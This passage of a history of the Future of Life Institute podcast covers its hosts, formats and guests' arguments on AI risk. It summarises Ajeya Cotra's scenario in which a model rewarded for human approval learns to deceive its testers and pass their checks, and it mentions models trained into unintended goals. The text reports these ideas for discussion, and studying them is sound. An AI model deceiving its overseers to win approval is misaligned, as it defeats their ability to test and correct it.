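Russell also argued that badly chosen objectives were already doing damage. He cited the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who likened the fossil fuel industry to an AI that maximises profit and has outwitted everyone else. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the harm. Russell's better example was Facebook. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about the company's practice of maximising clicks, LeCun said Facebook had dropped it years ago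 because it was the wrong objective. So a large, sophisticated company had made the kind of mistake that Pinker thought engineers didn't need warning about, though the result was nowhere near extinction.

Pinker worried that people could justify spending any amount on any danger, even "toxic killer gerbils", by multiplying a minute probability by all the humans who might ever live. Meanwhile, clever people would neglect climate change and pandemics. Russell said that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether that was wise. They also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thought exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy, while Russell thought the industry had lost public support by insisting nothing could go wrong.

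Even so, their forecasts were fairly close. Russell didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings to make people either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe, but only if they were free to discuss how it might fail. Pinker trusted ordinary engineering to deal with the realistic failures and thought talk of extinction hindered that work.

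### Critch and the ozone layer

Russell had assumed that a machine would pursue the objective its designers gave it. Two weeks later Hubinger, of MIRI, explained that a system can come out of training with a different goal from the one engineers used to train it. In September, Critch described how things could go wrong even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

Critch worked at CHAI and had written a report with David Krueger, a former guest on Conn's show. According to CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger Publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020), the report relates 29 areas of AI research to existential risk. The report also introduces the concept of "prepotent" AI, which people could not stop and which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has. Critch and Krueger thought that AI could become prepotent before it became superintelligent.

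On the podcast Critch distinguished four situations, according to whether one or many people were in charge and whether they had one AI or many. Companies have a commercial reason to solve the simplest case, with one owner and one AI, because customers don't want products that ignore them. No company has the same reason to solve the case of many owners and many AIs. Each firm's systems may serve that firm well while the firms compete in ways that harm everyone else, and each firm can treat the harm as somebody else's responsibility. Economists call such harm an externality. FLI reported that Critch considered this the most likely source of existential risk from AI. He also doubted that one group could avoid the problem by building a single dominant AI, because people tend to resist that much concentration of power.

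This is close to Pinker's own explanation of the damage from fossil fuels, which doesn't require anyone to be stupid. Pinker's main objection, that no competent engineer would build the machines in the frightening stories, therefore doesn't defeat Critch's argument. But the argument assumes that companies have solved the simplest case, which Russell and Hubinger gave reasons to doubt. If companies haven't solved it, the more familiar danger may come first.

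Critch also complained about the term "AI safety". He said that before 2018 it was hard to talk about AI causing human extinction, so people who worried about it used "AI safety" as a euphemism. By 2020 this had led some of them to claim that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". He wanted a separate term, "existential safety". Perry agreed that the old usage was confusing. A blogger quoted their exchange the following month in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020).

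In September 2021 Perry interviewed Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen about an externality that governments had managed to control, the destruction of ozone by chlorofluorocarbons. These chemicals, once common in industry, drift into the upper atmosphere, where a single chlorine atom from one of them can destroy a large amount of ozone. Solomon, an atmospheric chemist, had discovered that the surfaces of high-altitude polar clouds were crucial to the process. Andersen had helped industry give up the chemicals as co-chair of a technical panel under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out. Perry asked whether the Paris Agreement on climate had a similar panel. Like the December 2020 episode on smallpox eradication, the interview covered a global danger that people had dealt with, which was rare on a show mostly about future dangers.

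### Perry's last episode

FLI was trying to expand the podcast before Perry left. In the summer of 2021, it advertised for a full-time producer to work under the show's "Host and Director" on editing, promotion and audience figures (*Podcast Producer*). On 8 February 2022, it advertised the host's job. Jones (2022) wrote in *Special Newsletter* that the podcast reached 6,000 to 9,000 people per episode and came out about twice a month. FLI wanted someone with a plan for improving the podcast and "growing its audience".

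Perry's last episode came out on 4 March. His guests were Dario Amodei, who had appeared in the feed's first episode on AI in 2016, and his sister Daniela. They now ran Anthropic, a new AI company. For two hours they discussed its research on large models, how safety work fits into a race to build more powerful systems, and what it was like to work with a sibling. Perry introduced the episode as the Future of Life Institute Podcast, although the subject would once have belonged on his AI Alignment Podcast.

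FLI's newsletter called the episode "the last to be hosted by long-time Podcast Host Lucas Perry". FLI does not seem to have given a reason for his departure. The advertisement shows FLI was looking for a new host more than three weeks earlier, but not whether Perry had chosen to leave. The feed had no new episodes for seven months, until Gus Docker began as host in October 2022.

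## The podcast under Gus Docker since 2022

FLI resumed the podcast on 6 October 2022, seven months after Perry's last episode. The guest, Philip Reiner, discussed the systems governments use to control nuclear weapons and communicate in a crisis. FLI did not introduce a new host or explain the gap in the episode notes, so Docker's start date is an inference, though a fairly safe one. When FLI's Emilia Javorsky conducted two interviews in January 2023, FLI named her and called the episodes special, which suggests that someone else was already the regular host.

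FLI calls Docker "host and director", the title Perry had held, in *Gus Docker*, a profile on the podcast's website that also mentions his background in philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. FLI's other profile of him, also titled *Gus Docker*, adds that he is active in Effective Altruism Denmark. He had previously hosted the *Utilitarian Podcast*, about the moral theory that judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing.

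Docker seems to have said little in public about his aims as an interviewer. FLI credits him with "thoughtful curiosity" and with balancing scientific precision and accessibility, which would describe most good interviewers. He revealed more as a guest on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, where he compared the changes ahead to those between the Stone Age and today. He was excited about technologies for exploring consciousness and expected people to become much better at managing their mental health. Perry had similar interests, but Docker's show has gradually moved away from them.

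### Interviews in instalments

FLI released an episode every Thursday for the thirty weeks ending 27 April 2023, compared with about two a month under Perry. Only four of the thirty episodes were standalone interviews. In the rest, the same guest appeared for two or three weeks in a row. Several of these episodes end with a preview of "the next episode", so Docker probably recorded one long conversation with each guest and divided it up.

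This made the episodes shorter but not the interviews. Only eight of the thirty episodes ran longer than an hour, but the interview with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, ran for more than three hours over three weeks in January and February 2023. The last instalment was sometimes a "lightning round" of quick questions. Docker asked Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, whether humanity should settle Mars and what advice he had for teenagers.

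By late 2025 FLI had given up both the instalments and the weekly schedule, although it still advertised an episode "each week" on the podcast's website. Between 7 November 2025 and 12 June 2026, it released twenty episodes, or one about every eleven days, and eighteen of them ran longer than an hour. Early episode titles began with the guest's name, as in "Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence". Later titles are questions or claims followed by the name in brackets, as in "Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework? (with Ryan Kidd)". FLI changed the style between early 2024 and March 2025, probably to attract people who had never heard of the guest.

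Each of these later interviews opens with a preview of about a minute. FLI lists the chapters, offers a video version, and credits an outside producer, aipodcast.ing. In September 2025 FLI still sent listeners to a podcast website at the producer's address, but by December the site had its own address under FLI's name. Docker doesn't conduct every interview. The one with Kidd, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, came from another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, hosted by Nathan Labenz.

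### *Imagine A World*

The feed carried one eight-episode series during these years, *Imagine A World*, which Guillaume Riesen hosted in September and October 2023. It grew out of FLI's Worldbuilding Contest, which Anthony Aguirre and his colleague Anna Yelizarova had announced on Perry's show in February 2022. Contestants invented hopeful worlds set in 2045, and Riesen interviewed some of them for the series.

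In *Latest Episodes*, FLI asks listeners to imagine that humanity has avoided the climate crisis, major wars and the potential harms of AI. This premise is close to the "existential hope" of Conn's December episodes. Contestants also had to write a timeline from the present to 2045, so they needed to give some account of how people had solved these problems rather than just assume they had.

### The growing share of AI

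Docker's first three episodes were about nuclear war. After Reiner, he interviewed Brian Toon and Alan Robock, the two climate scientists who had explained nuclear winter to Conn in 2016. AI soon became the most common subject, and later almost the only one. In the table, an episode counts as about AI if AI is the main subject of its title and notes.

| Period | Host | Episodes | Mainly about AI | Share |
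|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2021 – 4 March 2022 | Perry | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| October – December 2022 | Docker | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| January – April 2023 | Docker | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| 7 November 2025 – 12 June 2026 | Docker | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Perry's three AI episodes were about FLI's grants for AI safety, Rohin Shah's research and Anthropic. His other six covered climate and security, the world economy, the ozone layer, biological risks, virtual reality and the Worldbuilding Contest. The early 2023 figure depends on judgement calls, because it excludes three episodes that discuss AI at some length: two with Tobias Baumann about reducing suffering in the far future, and one with the poker player Liv Boeree about destructive competition. Including them would make the count 14 of 17. The later figure involved no such calls. The podcast still covered other subjects between the last two periods.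 In 2024, for example, the journalist Annie Jacobsen described how a nuclear war might unfold.

FLI was also campaigning harder on AI. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, it called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But AI was already the main subject of six of the eleven episodes released that year before the letter, and it was the main subject of five of the next six. News about AI explains at least some of this focus. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Anders Sandberg discussed it on the show two weeks later.

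FLI doesn't seem to have said that the campaign changed what the podcast covers. It comes closest in Docker's profile, where it calls the podcast "part of a broader mission that includes grantmaking, education, and policy advocacy". Like the podcast, the institute has narrowed its focus. In December 2026 the headline on FLI's home page was "Fighting for a human future", and all four recent projects listed there were about AI or protecting people from it. Climate change, the subject of the podcast's first episode and of *Not Cool*, was no longer among the institute's focus areas.

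### What the guests argued

The early interviews were wide-ranging even when the guest knew a lot about AI. In November 2022 the economist Robin Hanson spent an hour on "grabby aliens", his theory of why humanity appeared so early. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so if life can develop around them, most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson proposes that some civilisations expand quickly and fill the space around them, which prevents new ones from arising there, so humanity had to appear early or not at all. He and Docker also discussed the simpler possibility that humanity is alone. The theory relies heavily on a single observation, the date at which humans appeared, so it is hard to know how seriously to take it.

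Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had estimated when AI might transform the world as thoroughly as the industrial revolution did. Her method, "biological anchors", uses the human brain as a rough guide to how much computing power such an AI would need. In the second of her three episodes, she described how a company could build a dangerous system while taking ordinary precautions. If the company rewards a model whenever people approve of its work, and the model understands those people well enough, it may learn to win their approval by deceiving them. Her scenario is more specific than the stories Steven Pinker had objected to on Perry's show, because it includes engineers who test the system and find that it passes.

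Sean Ekins, one of Javorsky's guests, said his company used AI to search for new medicines and normally steered it away from toxic molecules. When he and his colleagues reversed that preference, a very small change, the program generated VX, an existing nerve agent. A design on a computer is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make the chemical. Ekins and Javorsky discussed whether scientists should publish such findings, since a public warning can also give people ideas.

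In April 2023 Leahy returned for two episodes, the first 96 minutes long. He proposed what he called cognitive emulation as an alternative to making neural networks ever larger. Engineers would build systems that reason in steps similar to a person's, so that people could follow the reasoning and know its limits. Leahy used "magic" to mean the parts of a system that work without anyone understanding why, and he wanted as little of it as possible. Docker asked whether training on human data already makes an AI think like a human. It doesn't have to, since a network can produce human-sounding text by a process nothing like human thought. Leahy's plan therefore faces a difficult engineering problem, and also a commercial one, because a company that accepts more magic may get a more capable product sooner.

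Competition of this kind became a major theme in 2025. Luke Drago, who appeared that September, compared AI to oil. A government funded by oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because it doesn't need their work or their taxes. Drago feared that AI would have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere, and called this the "intelligence curse".

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, took the argument further in December 2025, in FLI's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*. He and Docker discussed "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose economic and then political influence without any AI seizing power. Duvenaud thought that investments or a basic income might not protect people who lost their jobs to AI, because property rights could erode too. Owners depend on the state to enforce those rights,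 and it may have little reason to keep doing so for people it no longer needs. He also thought that culture might shift until aligning AI with humanity became unpopular. Like Andrew Critch's argument in 2020, Duvenaud's doesn't require any AI to disobey its owner. It assumes that AI will replace nearly all useful human work, and how quickly people lose influence depends on how quickly that happens.

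Javorsky's essay on cancer, which FLI released as a recording of two hours and 43 minutes in March 2026, gives one reason to expect delays. Javorsky, a physician who directs FLI's futures programme, argued that a lack of intelligence isn't the main obstacle to curing cancer, although technology executives had promised that superintelligence would do it. Tumours vary enormously, the data about them are poor, and medicine often rewards the wrong things. She thought AI could still help to develop drugs, run trials and cut unnecessary bureaucracy. If she is right, the promise of a cure is a weak argument for racing to build superintelligence, which FLI opposes. But a superintelligence might also be very good at designing experiments and collecting data, so the obstacles she describes don't rule out a large benefit.

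Two months later Aguirre, by then FLI's chief executive, presented the institute's alternative. He argued against the race to replace people and in favour of AI tools built for particular purposes, with guardrails, human control and someone accountable for what they do. A single general system would probably outperform such tools, as Shah had said of Drexler's narrow services. If so, companies won't choose tools just because they are safer, and Aguirre's plan depends on governments restraining the competition. He and Docker therefore spent part of the episode discussing how to verify that companies follow the rules and how countries could cooperate.

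### Guests who disagree with FLI

Docker has interviewed people who don't share FLI's views. Hanson, who has long doubted that AI will suddenly escape human control, spent a second hour on the podcast in 2022 discussing whether the latest AI boom was different from earlier ones and when people should start worrying. Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI and opposed the 2023 letter, appeared in "Facing Superintelligence" in May 2025. On the other side, Docker interviewed Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, in early 2024.

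The balance looks different in the twenty episodes from November 2025 to June 2026. Judging by FLI's notes, none of the guests worked for a company building the most advanced models, and none argued against regulating AI. One had left OpenAI's safety team, another was investigating the company, and a third helped whistleblowers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford explained in April 2026 why he didn't consider AI a "normal technology". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the view that it is one, were not among the guests. People at AI companies may have declined invitations, but academic critics would presumably have been easier to find.

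The February 2026 episode with Andrea Miotti came closest to campaigning. Miotti runs Control AI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on AI systems able to outsmart and overpower humans. He compared the AI industry's lobbying with that of tobacco companies and suggested what listeners could do. In the episode notes, FLI linked to Control AI's tool for contacting lawmakers, with a tag in the link to identify visitors from the podcast. Conn's 2019 episode on autonomous weapons also argued for a ban, but FLI at least asked listeners which arguments they found convincing.

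From March 2026, several guests discussed the danger of people becoming attached to chatbots. Zak Stein worried about children who grow up with AI companions, and Michael Toscano saw chatbots as a rival to the family. In June, Claire Boine explained how the design and pricing of companion apps can make users dependent on them. Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, discussed the subject in October. Five days later, Meia Chita-Tegmark, who had told Conn in 2018 that the field was neglecting psychology, discussed how AI was changing it.

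FLI released at least eight episodes between late September and 2 December 2026, again all about AI. The first, *Visualizing Moloch*, was about a short film on the AI race. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off, and Boeree had explained the idea on the show in 2023. In November, Max Tegmark discussed swarms of AI agents in *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*, and Leahy returned twelve days later to discuss what an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, revealed about them.

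Aguirre returned on 2 December with FLI's *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. That made three of the four most recent guests founders of FLI, which owns the show. More than a year earlier, Docker had talked to William MacAskill about AI rights, the moral mistakes humanity might make, and whether people should strike deals with misaligned AI. MacAskill would have made a good opponent for Aguirre, but FLI gave them separate episodes.
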